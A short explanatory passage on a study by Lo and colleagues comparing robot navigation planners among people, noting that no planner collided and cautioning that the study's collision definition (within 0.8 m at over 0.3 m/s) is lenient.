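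None of the three planners had a collision, but a planner that assumed cooperation without any safety check would have collided in 70% of the trials. The lack of collisions should also be interpreted with some caution, because Lo and colleagues counted a collision only if the robot came within 0.8 metres of someone while moving faster than 0.3 m/s. They reasoned that people easily avoid slower objects. A robot that slowed to 0.3 m/s in time therefore could not be counted as colliding. A car or a heavy delivery robot would need a stricter limit.
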